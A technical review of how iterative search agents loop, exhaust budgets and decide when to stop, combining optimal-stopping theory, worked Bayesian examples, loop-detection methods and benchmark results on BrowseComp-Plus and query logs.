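# Query looping, budget exhaustion and stopping rules in iterative search agents

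## What a search agent does, and when another search is worth its cost

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by alternating between reasoning, calling a search tool and reading the results, until it answers or the harness ends the run. The harness is the software that passes the model's queries to the search tool, returns the results and can limit the exchange. Search agents grew out of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents for a question, usually once, and the model then uses them to write its answer. A single retrieval is often enough for a question about one fact. It often fails on a multi-hop question, whose answer combines facts from two or more documents, because the right query for the second document depends on what the first one says.

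An agent that can search repeatedly must decide when to stop, a decision that single retrieval doesn't require. After a few failed lookups, it may send nearly the same query again, drift to queries that lead away from the evidence, or continue until it hits a limit. It may also answer too soon, when one more query would have found the document it needed. Rules that reduce the time and money wasted on extra searches tend to increase the number of missed answers, and vice versa.

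### One question through the loop

Much later work builds on the format in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), in which a model repeatedly writes a thought, writes an action and reads what the action returned. One such round is a turn. A thought only adds text that the model can use at the next step. The actions used a deliberately simple Wikipedia tool. Searching for a name returned the first five sentences of the page with that name or, if no such page existed, a handful of similar titles. A lookup returned the next sentence on the current page that contained a given string. The finish action submitted the answer.

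One of their examples asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny (an episode of mountain building) extends into. The agent first searches for the Colorado orogeny and gets a short description that doesn't mention an eastern sector. It looks up "eastern sector" on the same page and learns that this part extends into the High Plains, which completes the first hop. It then searches for "High Plains", but this search fails because the page only has a note that the name refers to one of two distinct land regions. The agent tries "High Plains (United States)" instead. The new page gives a rise from around 1,800 to 7,000 feet, and the agent finishes with that range after five turns.

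The authors wrote this run by hand as a demonstration for the model to imitate, so it shows how recovery should go. The failed search was still useful because it revealed that the name was ambiguous. Looping means repeating the same or a near-identical search without gaining new information. Similar wording alone does not establish it, since the query that worked here was the failed one with two words added.

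The model did less well on its own. Yao and colleagues sampled 50 failed runs of PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, and sorted them by hand. In 23% of them, the search returned nothing useful, and they observed that the model then struggled to recover and reformulate. Another 47% were reasoning errors, including runs where the model kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions and could not get out of the loop.

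### Budgets and endings

A budget limits the turns, tool calls, tokens, time or money an agent can use on one question. These limits measure different things. A turn may contain several tool calls. Tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, add up faster than turns because the model normally rereads the whole record at every step, so the tenth search uses more tokens than the first. Time depends largely on how fast the search service responds.

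A limit on actions also works differently from a penalty for each search. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave their agents eight actions per question, including the final answer. In one variant they also deducted 0.05 points per search, with a correct answer worth one point. With only the limit, the first seven actions carry no penalty. When searches are penalized, each one has to add more to the expected score than it takes away, which makes it possible to calculate when to stop.

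A run can end in four ways:

- The agent chooses to answer.
- The harness forces an answer by removing every other action, as Zhang and colleagues' harness did in some runs after five results in a row that the agent itself had judged useless.
- The agent abstains, which means that it ends with a statement that it did not find the answer or that nobody can know it.
- The budget runs out and there is no output at all.

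Graders usually count the last case as a wrong answer, which is harsh on an agent that could have guessed correctly. It also makes accuracy alone a poor guide to what happened, because an agent that guessed wrong and an agent that never guessed both score zero.

### The test questions and the scores

A few question sets recur throughout the research. HotpotQA questions require reasoning over two or more Wikipedia passages. 2WikiMultihopQA questions are similar but draw on both Wikipedia and the structured database Wikidata. MuSiQue chains single-fact questions into questions of two to four hops, and is designed to exclude those that a model could answer by skipping a hop.

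BrowseComp is much harder. According to *LakeQA* (2026), annotators wrote each of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions by starting from a known fact and adding conditions until only that fact fitted. They checked that up to five simple searches did not reveal the answer, and added more conditions if another person could find it within ten minutes. The answers are short and easy to verify once found. *FALCA* (2026) adds that solving these questions often requires rewording queries repeatedly and ruling out candidates that satisfy only some of the conditions. A run of failed searches is therefore normal on BrowseComp but would be a bad sign on HotpotQA. BrowseComp-Plus takes questions from BrowseComp and replaces the live web with a fixed collection of documents, so that every agent searches the same material.

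Exact match and F1 are two ways to score short answers. Exact match gives one point if the answer is the same string as the reference, usually after removing capitals, punctuation and articles, and zero otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If P is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, then F1 = 2PR/(P + R). Suppose the reference is "1,800 to 7,000 ft" and an agent answers "between 1,800 and 7,000 ft". Three words match, so P is 3/5, R is 3/4 and F1 is 0.67, while exact match is zero. The wrong answer "1,800 to 9,000 ft" has an F1 of 0.75. Zhang and colleagues count an answer as correct if its F1 is at least 0.6, so they would accept both. Exact match can reject correct answers. In 29% of the failed runs that Yao and colleagues examined, the agent had the right answer in a form that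 did not match the label.

Their scores also show that search did not automatically improve accuracy in 2022. On HotpotQA, the ReAct agent reached 27.4% exact match, compared with 29.4% for the same model reasoning from memory and 33.4% for a majority vote over 21 answers from memory. The best result, 35.1%, came from letting the agent search, then falling back on the vote if it had no answer after seven steps. The seven-step limit was already a stopping rule, meaning any rule that ends the search, whether the model or the harness applies it, and most of its value came from having the vote to fall back on.

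### Stopping as a sequential decision

The statistician Abraham Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, described tests in which the experimenter decides after every trial whether to accept the hypothesis, reject it, or make another observation, so the number of trials isn't fixed in advance. A search agent similarly chooses after every result whether to answer, give up, or search again.

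Ross (1968), in *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop*, considered an object hidden in one of several boxes. Each look into a box has a cost and may miss the object even if it is there. Finding the object earns a reward and ends the search, but the searcher may quit at any time. Ross proved that the searcher should never quit while the chance of finding the object by looking in some box, multiplied by the reward, exceeds the cost of that look. *Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem* adds a location that no search can reach. That location is the main concern for a search agent, because the answer may not be in the index.

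Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, apply this reasoning to AI agents. Their agent lacks a piece of information that past records may or may not contain. It can search the records, at a cost, or ask a human, which costs more and may involve a wait. They call an agent blocked when it has no other work to do in the meantime. Their first theorem is that a blocked agent should keep searching until its failed searches reach a certain number, then ask. The agent can ignore the rest of its history because every failure in their model carries the same information.

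The number of failed searches the agent should allow before asking the human depends heavily on the cost of interrupting them. In their illustration, the records hold the information with probability 0.6, each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there, and a search costs 0.1. If interrupting the human costs 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once. If it costs 3, the agent should ask after one failed search, at 8 after three, and at 60 after six.

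### A worked example

The same reasoning applies to an agent that can stop searching and answer from memory. Suppose the source holds the answer with probability p = 0.8. If it does, a new query finds the answer with probability q = 0.4. An answer from memory is right with probability m = 0.15. A correct answer is worth one point, and each search subtracts c points.

How much should the agent believe in the source after k failures? There are two ways to get k failures in a row. The answer may be there and every query missed it, which has probability p(1 − q)ᵏ. Or the answer was never there, which has probability 1 − p. By Bayes' rule, the belief that the source holds the answer is the first as a share of both:

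belief after k failures = p(1 − q)ᵏ / (p(1 − q)ᵏ + 1 − p)

One more search succeeds with probability belief × q. Success raises the chance of a right answer from m to 1, a gain of 1 − m. So another search is worth its cost as long as

belief × q × (1 − m) > c

This is Ross's test with a reward of 1 − m. The left side falls with every failed search, so if the next search isn't worth running, no later one will be either. The table gives the left side for a source that probably holds the answer and for one with an even chance of holding it.

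| Failed searches so far | Belief (p = 0.8) | Worth of the next search | Belief (p = 0.5) | Worth of the next search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.272 | 0.50 | 0.170 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.240 | 0.38 | 0.128 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.201 | 0.26 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.158 | 0.18 | 0.060 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.116 | 0.11 | 0.039 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.081 | 0.07 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.16 | 0.053 | 0.04 | 0.015 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.034 | 0.03 | 0.009 |

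With p = 0.8 and c = 0.10, the agent should stop after five failed searches. Halving c to 0.05 raises that number to seven, while lowering p to 0.5 and keeping c at 0.10 reduces it to two.

Stopping after fewer failures wastes fewer searches but misses more answers. Under the five-failure rule, the agent makes five useless searches on every question whose answer the source lacks, and it misses the answer to 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of the questions whose answer the source holds. The seven-failure rule wastes seven searches and misses about 3%, while the two-failure rule wastes two and misses 36%. Even an agent that stops at the right point will sometimes waste searches or miss an answer. Premature stopping means ending the search when more searching would have been worthwhile.

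Searching too long does little harm when the source is good, but when the source is doubtful it is worse than never searching. The score here is the chance of a right answer minus the average cost of searching, with c = 0.10. For p = 0.8, stopping after five failures scores 0.49, continuing to eight scores 0.46, and answering from memory at once scores 0.15. For p = 0.5, stopping after two failures scores 0.24, answering at once still scores 0.15, and continuing to eight scores 0.04.

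### Repeated queries, and sources that differ

The calculation assumes fresh queries. If the agent instead sends a near-identical query, one that shares almost all its words or meaning with an earlier one, to an index that has not changed, it will get almost the same results, so q is close to zero. The next search is then worth close to nothing, whatever the agent believes about the source. With q = 0, the formula leaves that belief unchanged after a failed search, because the query would have failed whatever the source contained. The search therefore uses up c without giving the agent an answer or a reason to stop.

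This causes trouble for any rule that only counts failures. Suppose an agent has failed five times, with the last four queries repeating the first. In the example, a count of five means the agent should stop. But it has made only one distinct attempt, so its belief should be 0.71, not 0.24, and a truly different query would be worth 0.24 points, more than twice its cost. The agent should therefore change the query. A sound rule has to count distinct attempts, which requires some way to tell a rewording that reaches new material, like the one that found the High Plains, from one that does not.

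The right number of failures before stopping also varies by source. The table shows the effect of p, but the quality of the search tool matters too, and the threshold can be low because the tool is very good or because it is very bad. Keep p at 0.8 and c at 0.10. If a query finds an existing answer 90% of the time, two failures are nearly conclusive and the agent should stop there. At 40%, the right number is five. At 10%, the first search is worth 0.068, which is less than c, so the agent should not begin.

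*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979), the standard economic treatment of sources that differ in cost and possible yield, shows that the best strategy gives each source its own reservation price. This is the fallback value at which exploring the source stops being worthwhile. For the first search in the example, the reservation price is about 0.69, so an agent that is more than 69% sure of its answer from memory should not search at all. Weitzman assumes that exploring a source once reveals everything in it, but a search can miss something the index contains.

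A threshold can also be tuned too closely to its test conditions. Zhang and colleagues chose their limit of five useless results using sources that recovered after at most three failures, and they report that the rule can stop just before a slower source recovers.

### When a wrong answer costs something

So far a wrong answer and no answer have both scored zero, so the agent has had no reason to abstain. Now suppose a wrong answer loses w points. Answering from memory then scores m − (1 − m)w on average and abstaining scores zero, so answering is better only if m > w/(1 + w). If the penalty equals the reward (w = 1), the agent should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. If w = 9, the threshold rises to 90%. At m = 0.15, abstaining is better for any penalty of 0.18 or more.

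*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reaches the same condition by proposing that tests state a confidence target t in their instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error, which makes answering worthwhile exactly when confidence exceeds t. Few tests do anything similar, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The paper also points out that access to search does not remove the incentive to guess, because if answers are graded only as right or wrong, guessing is still the best policy whenever the search has failed. An agent trained on such scores has therefore been rewarded for guessing after a failed search.

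The penalty also changes how long the agent should search, though usually only slightly. When the agent falls back on abstaining instead of guessing, a success is worth the full point instead of 0.85. At p = 0.8 the thresholds stay at five and seven. At p = 0.5 and c = 0.10, the search after the second failure is now worth 0.106, slightly more than c, so the agent should search a third time.

### Where the assumptions fail

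The least realistic assumption is that queries succeed or fail independently. If the crucial page uses a term that the agent has not thought of, all its queries will miss for the same reason. Several failures are then weaker evidence that the answer is absent, and they also make the next query in the same style less likely to succeed. The formula therefore lowers the belief that the answer is there too quickly and keeps q too high. Hall (1976) let the probability of overlooking the object vary randomly from one search to the next, whereas older search theory had fixed it, and found conditions under which a rule similar to the classical one still minimises the expected cost of finding the object. An agent's queries may not meet those conditions. A failed query can also make the next one more likely to succeed, as the first High Plains search did, but this cannot happen in the model.

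The model also assumes that the agent knows when it has succeeded. Wang and colleagues state that a successful search in their setting is correct and observable. But on BrowseComp, an agent may mistake a candidate that meets four out of five conditions for the answer.

On multi-hop questions, a search can be necessary even if it has no chance of yielding the answer itself. In the Colorado example, the first search could not have produced the elevation, but no answer was possible without it. Ross gives a numerical case of the same difficulty with two boxes. Every look costs 50, and finding the object earns 100. The object is in the first box with probability 0.4, and a look there is certain to find it. Otherwise it is in the second, where each look finds it 65% of the time. No single look is worth taking, since the best has an expected reward of 40, and no plan of two looks is worthwhile either.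 But a plan of up to three looks has an expected value of about 2 after costs, because an empty first box makes it certain that the object is in the second. An agent that considers only the expected return from the next search would quit at the start. For multi-hop questions, the reward in the formula therefore has to include progress towards the answer, which is hard to quantify.

Finally, Wang and colleagues assume that the agent knows p and q or has estimates of them, and leave the case of unknown chances to future research. A working agent can't observe either value. It can estimate m from its own confidence and check each result for signs that the source is the right one, but both judgements may be wrong. In the example, an error in p alone, from 0.5 to 0.8, moves the stopping point from two failures to five.

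## Repeated and wandering searches in the records of working agents

A near-identical query uses as much of an agent's search budget as a new one and rarely finds anything new, so it matters how often agents send them. The largest public record of agents' searches comes from *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 14.44 million requests that outside agents sent to DeepResearchGym, a free search service for researchers, between June and December 2025. The service searches fixed snapshots of the web, so an agent that repeats a query can't expect the index to have changed.

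The logs record queries, times and network addresses, but not which agent sent a query or what question it was working on, so Ning and colleagues had to reconstruct the sessions. They trained a classifier to score, from 0 to 1, whether two queries belong to the same research task. They then compared each new query with the latest query in each session from the same address, and added it to the best-matching session if the score was at least 0.5 and no more than ten minutes separated the two queries. Otherwise, the new query started its own session. This produced 3.97 million sessions. Nearly half contain a single query, and about 90% of the rest contain ten or fewer.

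GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, then labelled a sample of the steps from one query to the next as narrowing the query, broadening it, moving to a related aspect of the topic, or repeating it. Repeats include identical queries and rewordings with the same meaning, such as "Handi-Snacks parent company" followed by "Who owns Handi-Snacks". A Google model labelled 2,000 of the same steps, and its labels matched GPT-5 nano's on 95% of them.

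By this definition, 32% of all steps were repetitions. The share was 18% in sessions that required comparison or analysis and 34% in fact-seeking sessions, which made up 89% of the sample. In the fact-seeking sessions, it also rose with session length, to 43% by the ninth step. Part of that rise may be a selection effect, because an agent that finds its fact after three queries isn't counted in the figure for the ninth step.

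Most repeated queries returned documents the agent already had. Ning and colleagues re-ran the queries and measured the overlap between successive result lists as the number of documents in both lists divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 78% for repeated queries, or about nine shared documents in two lists of ten, and 7% when the agent moved to a related aspect.

The logs don't record whether any agent answered correctly, or answered at all, so the 43% figure can't be read as a failure rate. One agent might find out who owns a company and then reword its query to see whether a second source agrees. Another might reword the same query because it failed to find the owner. The log would look the same in both cases. Some repeats may also come from the way requests were grouped into sessions. All 14.44 million requests came from 558 addresses, and if a laboratory runs several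 agents on the same question at once, the session rule can merge them into one session that seems full of repeats. Linking repetition to accuracy requires runs with graded answers, such as those on BrowseComp-Plus.

Drift is even harder to find in these logs. The most common step, at 37%, was a move to a related aspect. Some of those moves must have led away from the evidence, but multi-hop questions require the same kind of move, as when the ReAct agent went from the Colorado orogeny to the High Plains. Agents broadened the query in only 9% of steps, and after nearly half of those steps they immediately narrowed it again.

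### When repeats begin

Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026), in *A Picture of Agentic Search*, ran the agents themselves, so they knew which question every query belonged to. They used three small open agents, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, whose developers had trained them to search by reinforcement learning. They compared each query with the earlier ones in the same run and sorted the changes into five types:

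- The agent adds words to the previous query.
- It removes words from the previous query.
- It sends the previous query again.
- It sends an exact copy of an older query.
- It changes the query in some other way.

The agents added or removed words only in their first few searches, and they began repeating the previous query at the third search. They copied older queries more often than they repeated the previous one, and tended to alternate between a substantially new query and an old one. A check that compares each query only with the one before it would miss this pattern, since no two consecutive queries match in a run such as A, B, A, C, A.

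This behaviour was nearly the same with a plain keyword search as with a better search that used a stronger model to reorder the results. Pezzuti and colleagues attribute it to the agents' size and training. They also found that a small agent can search too little on most questions and far too much on a few. The smaller of two versions of the agent Search-R1 usually answered without searching, but its longest run contained 186 searches. Current agents are much stronger than these, so the repeat rates may not apply to them.

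### New wording, old results

Rewording a failed search often returns many of the same documents. *ITER* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 26,482 runs of Tongyi-DeepResearch, an open research agent from Alibaba that received ten documents per search. On average, 7.6 of the ten were new at the second search, 6.6 at the third, and 3.9 from the eighth on.

The agent changed the wording of its queries but stayed on the same topic. Chen and colleagues scored how close two queries were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. Successive queries averaged 0.66, other pairs from the same run 0.58, and pairs from different runs 0.24. By the eighth search, six out of ten results were still documents the agent had retrieved before, and it had already read many of them. Of the documents it opened, 55% came back in a later search, and 44% of those reappearances were in first place.

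The search tool causes part of the problem, because it normally receives only the latest query and no record of what the agent has already seen. Chen and colleagues trained a search tool that also receives the original question, the agent's reasoning and its earlier queries, and that learns to give a lower rank to documents the agent has already read. With this tool, the agent answered 49.2% of BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly, compared with 45.3% with a version that received only the current query.

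A search that finds nothing new can still be useful, though, because it can lead the agent back to a page it skipped. In a separate set of runs, the main result list contained only unseen documents, and a second list showed any documents that had come up again. In the runs that ended with a correct answer, 27% of the visits to useful documents were to ones that an earlier search had returned but the agent had not opened at the time.

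### Two ways to detect a loop

The stricter of the two usual methods comes from *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026). It counts a step as a loop if the agent repeats a tool call from earlier in the same run, with the same arguments, and gets the same observation back. The test ignores spacing and the order of the arguments, but the returned text must match character for character. It covers the whole run, so it catches an agent that goes back to an older query.

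The other method compares the queries themselves, by their words or their meaning, without using the results. A simple measure of word overlap divides the number of words that two queries share by the number that appear in either. The table applies both methods to four pairs of queries. The first pair comes from the DeepResearchGym logs, the second comes from the Colorado example, and the last two are invented.

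| Earlier query | Later query | What the later query does | Same call and same observation? | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handi-Snacks parent company | who owns Handi-Snacks | Asks the same thing again | No | 0.20 |
| High Plains | High Plains (United States) | Finds the right page | No | 0.50 |
| average temperature Durban 2024 | average temperature Durban 2025 | Asks something different | No | 0.60 |
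| UK excess deaths 2023 | UK excess deaths 2023 | Returns the same pages, one with a new time stamp | No | 1.00 |

The first and last pairs are repeats, but the strict test misses the first because the wording changed and the last because a time stamp changed. Word overlap catches the last pair, but any threshold low enough to catch the Handi-Snacks pair would also flag the two useful searches, which share more words. Comparing the queries by meaning would probably catch the Handi-Snacks pair, but it might also flag the Durban pair, whose queries differ by a single digit.

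The strict test can also flag a search that the agent needed. Many harnesses shorten a long run by replacing its older steps with a summary. If the summary leaves out a detail, the agent has to repeat the search to get it back, and the test counts this as a loop.

Counting new documents, as in the Tongyi-DeepResearch analysis, doesn't depend on how queries are worded. It would catch both repeats in the table if the search returned the same pages. But it can't detect drift, because an agent that wanders off its topic may get ten new documents every time.

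Some evidence supports treating exact repeats separately from near-duplicates. Chen, Singh and colleagues found that the odds of failure were 1.62 times as high in runs with an exact loop as in runs without one. For near-duplicate calls the ratio was 0.68, so these were more common in runs that succeeded. However, the tasks were coding problems, in which a near-duplicate call might just inspect the next cell of a grid, so the near-duplicate result may not apply to reworded search queries.

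### Loop rates, and training against loops

Most of the *DeLoop* results come from CodeGym, which turns coding problems into tasks that an agent solves through a series of tool calls. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, looped at least once in 29% of runs when it had its full history and in 57% when the harness summarised older steps. With summarisation, the rate for Google's much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 21% to 34%.

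To test whether agents repeated calls because they had forgotten them, Chen, Singh and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B 300 summarised histories, with and without the record of its most recent call, and asked for its next action. It repeated that call 3% of the time with the record and 49% without it. But in a quarter of the summarised runs, the agent repeated a call even though the call's exact text was still in its context.

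Looping runs failed more often, at 85% against 68% for Qwen3-8B and 48% against 12% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The loops may not have caused the failures, since a hard task makes both more likely.

Their training method takes its examples from the loops. Given the history just before a repeated call, the model learns to prefer the first later action that breaks the loop over the repeated call. Nobody has to supply correct answers, and most of the examples came from failed runs.

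Training on 8,000 such pairs cut Qwen3-8B's loop rate from 57.3% to 6.1% and its average run from 15 steps to 4.7, but raised its success rate only from 25.1% to 25.9%. The larger Qwen3-32B's success rate rose more, from 37.7% to 44.8%, as its loop rate fell from 38.5% to 12.9%. On BrowseComp-Plus, the one test of web research, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on a wider mix of tasks looped in 1.2% of runs instead of 22.4%, but its accuracy stayed the same. For that model, exact loops seem to have wasted searches more than they caused missed answers.

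The trained model also avoids loops partly by finishing sooner. At 250 points where the original model had looped, the trained one ended the task 24% of the time, compared with 4% before training. This caused no visible harm on CodeGym, but more aggressive training did. One setting cut the loop rate to 0.7%, but runs averaged 1.6 steps and the success rate was only 19.3%. A lower loop rate is therefore an improvement only if accuracy holds up, since an agent can also avoid loops by stopping too early.

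A harness can also block a repeated call and return the earlier result with a warning. This avoids running the tool again but does little to stop the model from proposing repeated calls. Qwen3-8B proposed them in 71% of tasks with the block and 70% without it, and its runs were about the same length.

### Whether a repeating agent changes course

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, tested what a model does when its history contains several repeated actions. They ran agents on simulated websites, found runs in which an agent kept issuing the same invalid action, and froze them at the third and the sixth repetition. They gave the frozen history to a range of models and asked each for the next action. In one case the agent is looking for an order from April 2023 and has clicked three times on a link that doesn't exist. A judge model gave 0 points for clicking it again, 1 for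 doing something else without mentioning the repetition, and 2 for recognising the repetition and changing its approach.

Llama-3.1-70B repeated the action in 59% of cases, GPT-4o in 35%, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 33% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 23%. Size made little difference within the Qwen2.5 family, where the rate was 35% for the 7-billion-parameter version and 31% for the version ten times as large. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are out of date, although much newer models still loop in the CodeGym results.

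The rates may not apply to search, where a repeated query still returns something that looks like an answer. Most of the models were also continuing a run that another model had begun, which may make repetition easier or harder to stop than in a run of their own. The judge was also imperfect. Across the whole benchmark, it matched the human score in 76% of the cases that Zhang, Sun and colleagues checked.

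### Searching too long and stopping too soon

Two cases from FutureSearch's *Deep Research* (2025), a comparison of commercial research tools, show how hard it is to say in general whether an agent should persist. In the first, the task was to find how many excess deaths per million people the UK had had by the end of 2023, according to the website Our World in Data. Perplexity's tool searched for variants of "UK excess deaths per million 2023" six times and found the same four or five sources each time. The figure was in an interactive chart and in the data behind it. More rewording would not have helped, because the tool had already found the right place and needed another way to read it.

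The other question asked for the original source of a claim that the United States needs over 200,000 more cybersecurity workers. The claim cited CyberSeek, a website with an interactive map. OpenAI's tool failed to read the map but found a mention of job-postings data from the company Lightcast. It then stopped searching and gave the claim itself as the source. Perplexity's tool also had trouble with the website but kept going and correctly answered Lightcast.

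The same tool persisted in both cases, but was right to do so in only one. FutureSearch chose these cases because they were instructive, so they don't show how common either mistake was. The products are from early 2025.

Stopping too soon is harder to detect than looping, because the record of a short run looks the same whether the agent was efficient or careless. Researchers can detect it when they know what the agent would have found had it continued. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built simulated online shops in which exactly one product best meets each request. Their hardest tasks have 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. In a neutral shop, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, set to high reasoning effort, bought the best product in 90% of runs. When the shop promoted other products through sponsored slots, biased rankings and similar devices, the agent stopped on the first page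 in all 50 runs and bought a product that met the fixed requirements but wasn't the best.

A request for the cheapest or lightest product is especially vulnerable to this, since an agent can't confirm from any single page that nothing better exists. Stopping after a few acceptable options makes sense if the first results are a fair sample, but they aren't when a shop ranks products in its own interest. In another experiment, Li and colleagues moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot and changed nothing else. Agents then opened it in all 60 runs, up from 45, and bought it in 48, up from none.

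Li and colleagues also read 200 runs from across their tests. The agents that succeeded had generally searched more widely than those that failed, but agents in both groups often wrote that they had searched enough. GPT-5.6 Sol was capable of searching further, and it found the best product in 80% of runs on the hardest tasks when a harness made it establish the user's objective before browsing and verify its choice before buying.

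## Six agents on BrowseComp-Plus: which searches find anything

BrowseComp-Plus makes it easier to judge whether a search was worth making because, unlike the live web, it has a fixed collection of documents, and people have marked the ones that matter for each question. To build it, Chen, Ma and colleagues (*BrowseComp-Plus*, 2025) gave OpenAI's o3 the BrowseComp questions with their answers and asked it for web pages that supported each clue. Fourteen students spent over 400 hours checking the pages, and 830 of the 1,266 questions were kept. On average, a question has 6.1 evidence documents, which support the steps to the answer, and 2.9 of these are gold documents, which contain the answer. Most of the other documents in the collection of 100,195 are distractors that came up in web searches for parts of the questions.

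A paper published in August 2026 compared six open-weight agents on these questions. All six ran in the same harness, with a limit of 128 turns, and used the same search tool, which compares a query with each document by meaning and returns the five closest. The collection always contained the answer, so no search failed because the answer was missing.

| Agent | Accuracy | Search turns per question | Queries per search turn | Near-identical queries |
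|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 10.6 | 1.87 | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 27.1 | 1.01 | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 19.3 | 1.49 | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 12.4 | 1.74 | 0.4% |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | 52.2% | 27.7 | 1.00 | 1.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 31.8 | 1.00 | 5.0% |

The most accurate agent, GLM 5.1, made a median of 14 searches per question, and the least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, made 33. Tongyi-DeepResearch gave no answer in 38% of its runs because its context filled up before it could answer. It was right in 84% of the runs it finished, but those runs were on easier questions, since the other five agents also did worse than usual on the questions it left unanswered.

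### Most searches brought in no new evidence

Depending on the agent, 77% to 94% of search episodes found no new evidence documents. Between 50% and 70% of all episodes returned no evidence documents at all, and another 20% to 29% returned only ones the agent had already retrieved.

These percentages make the agents look more wasteful than they were. Each question has only about six evidence documents, so in a run of 30 episodes, at most about six can find a new one. At least 80% will therefore look useless however good the queries are. Searches that only rule out a candidate also count as useless.

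Runs that retrieved a gold document usually did so early. By the fifth episode, GLM 5.1 had retrieved one in 52% of its runs and Tongyi-DeepResearch in 29%. By the 25th, every agent was within 4 to 10 percentage points of its final share, which ranged from 60% to 86%. An agent that has found nothing after 25 episodes is therefore unlikely to find a gold document later. The team's conclusion that a run finds one early or not at all is slightly too strong, since a few runs in every hundred did find one after that point.

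Many agents nevertheless kept going. Incorrect runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as correct ones. On average, their last new piece of evidence arrived at most seven episodes later than it did in correct runs, so most of the extra length came after it. *OpenResearcher* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference in 97,000 runs by gpt-oss-120b on another set of questions, where successful runs averaged 22 searches and failed ones averaged 49.

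### Repeated queries and accuracy

To measure repetition, the team calculated the word overlap between each query and the one before it. An overlap of at least 0.85 counted as a repeat and one below 0.25 as a new angle. Anything in between counted as adding or dropping a condition.

This is a strict definition of a repeat. If an agent replaces one word in a query of twelve different words, the two queries share 11 of 13 words, an overlap of 0.846, which is just below the threshold. The same change to a shorter query lowers the overlap further, and the second Handi-Snacks query would count as a new angle. The measure also misses cases where an agent returns to an older query. This probably explains much of the difference between the rates in the table, all 5% or lower, and the 32% in the DeepResearchGym logs, where rewordings counted as repeats.

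Agents that repeated themselves less tended to be more accurate. The rank correlation between repeat rate and accuracy was −0.83, where −1 would mean that one ranking exactly reverses the other.

But six agents are too few to establish much. If repetition had nothing to do with accuracy, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would arise about 6% of the time. The team also compared several behaviours and singled out this one as the strongest, which makes a chance result more likely. Without gpt-oss-120b, the correlation weakens to −0.70. The agents differ in size and training, and a weak model may repeat itself and answer badly without one causing the other.

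### Different agents on the same question

Hard questions make every agent search longer, so a better test compares agents on the same question. The team did this with 4,919 runs. On 366 questions, some agents retrieved a gold document and others did not. The agents that retrieved one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others.

Repeats also predicted failure here, but weakly. When an agent's share of repeats was one standard deviation higher, it was 1.9 percentage points less likely to retrieve a gold document. Repeats no longer predicted wrong answers once the team controlled for how much gold evidence the agent had retrieved. This fits the idea that repeats do harm by replacing searches that might have found something. However, the effect lost statistical significance when the team also controlled for which agent was searching, so it may only show that weaker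 agents repeat themselves more.

Long searches were much more clearly associated with wrong answers. When agents disagreed on a question, the correct ones had made 14 fewer searches on average, and their share of the gold documents was 54 percentage points higher. The natural explanation is that agents stop when they find the answer and keep looking when they don't. If so, a long search is mainly a symptom of failure, and cutting it short would save searches without correcting the answer.

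Older results seem to point the other way, with agents that searched more in 2025 generally being more accurate. Chen, Ma and colleagues found that GPT-5 and o3 made more than 20 searches per question, while Qwen3-32B made about one and got only 10% right. When they raised the reasoning effort of the smaller gpt-oss model from low to high, its searches rose from about 2 to 24 and its accuracy from 13% to 35%. Higher effort also gives the model more time to think, so the gain can't be attributed to the extra searches alone.

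*Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of searching. Its harness made GLM-4.5 continue when it would otherwise have stopped, which more than doubled its tool use and raised its accuracy on BrowseComp from 19% to 27%. Further searching brought diminishing gains. An agent that stops after two searches has usually stopped too soon, but all six agents in the 2026 comparison averaged at least ten search turns. More searching can therefore help an agent that tends to quit early, even if the longest searches mostly fail.

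Sending several queries in one turn was the only behaviour that still predicted correct answers after the team controlled for the agent and the evidence it had retrieved. Each standard deviation increase predicted accuracy 2 to 4 percentage points higher. *W&D* (2026) tested parallel calls directly on BrowseComp. One tool call per turn gave 66% accuracy in about 46 turns, while three gave 68% in about 24 turns but used roughly 71 calls in total. Changing the number of calls per turn during the run had a larger effect. Accuracy was 74% when the agent started with many calls per turn and reduced the number, and 63% when it started with few and increased it.

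### What the agents already knew

Agents can often answer these questions from memory, although the figure of 2.2% seems to show otherwise. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested this by taking away the tools. Given four attempts per question, GLM 5.1 found the right answer at least once on 23% of questions and Kimi K2.6 on 26%. *LiveBrowseComp* then gave the agents a search tool but removed every evidence and gold document from the collection, and the scores fell to 9% for GLM 5.1 and 2% for Kimi K2.6. Searching without finding support led the agents away from answers they could have given from memory.

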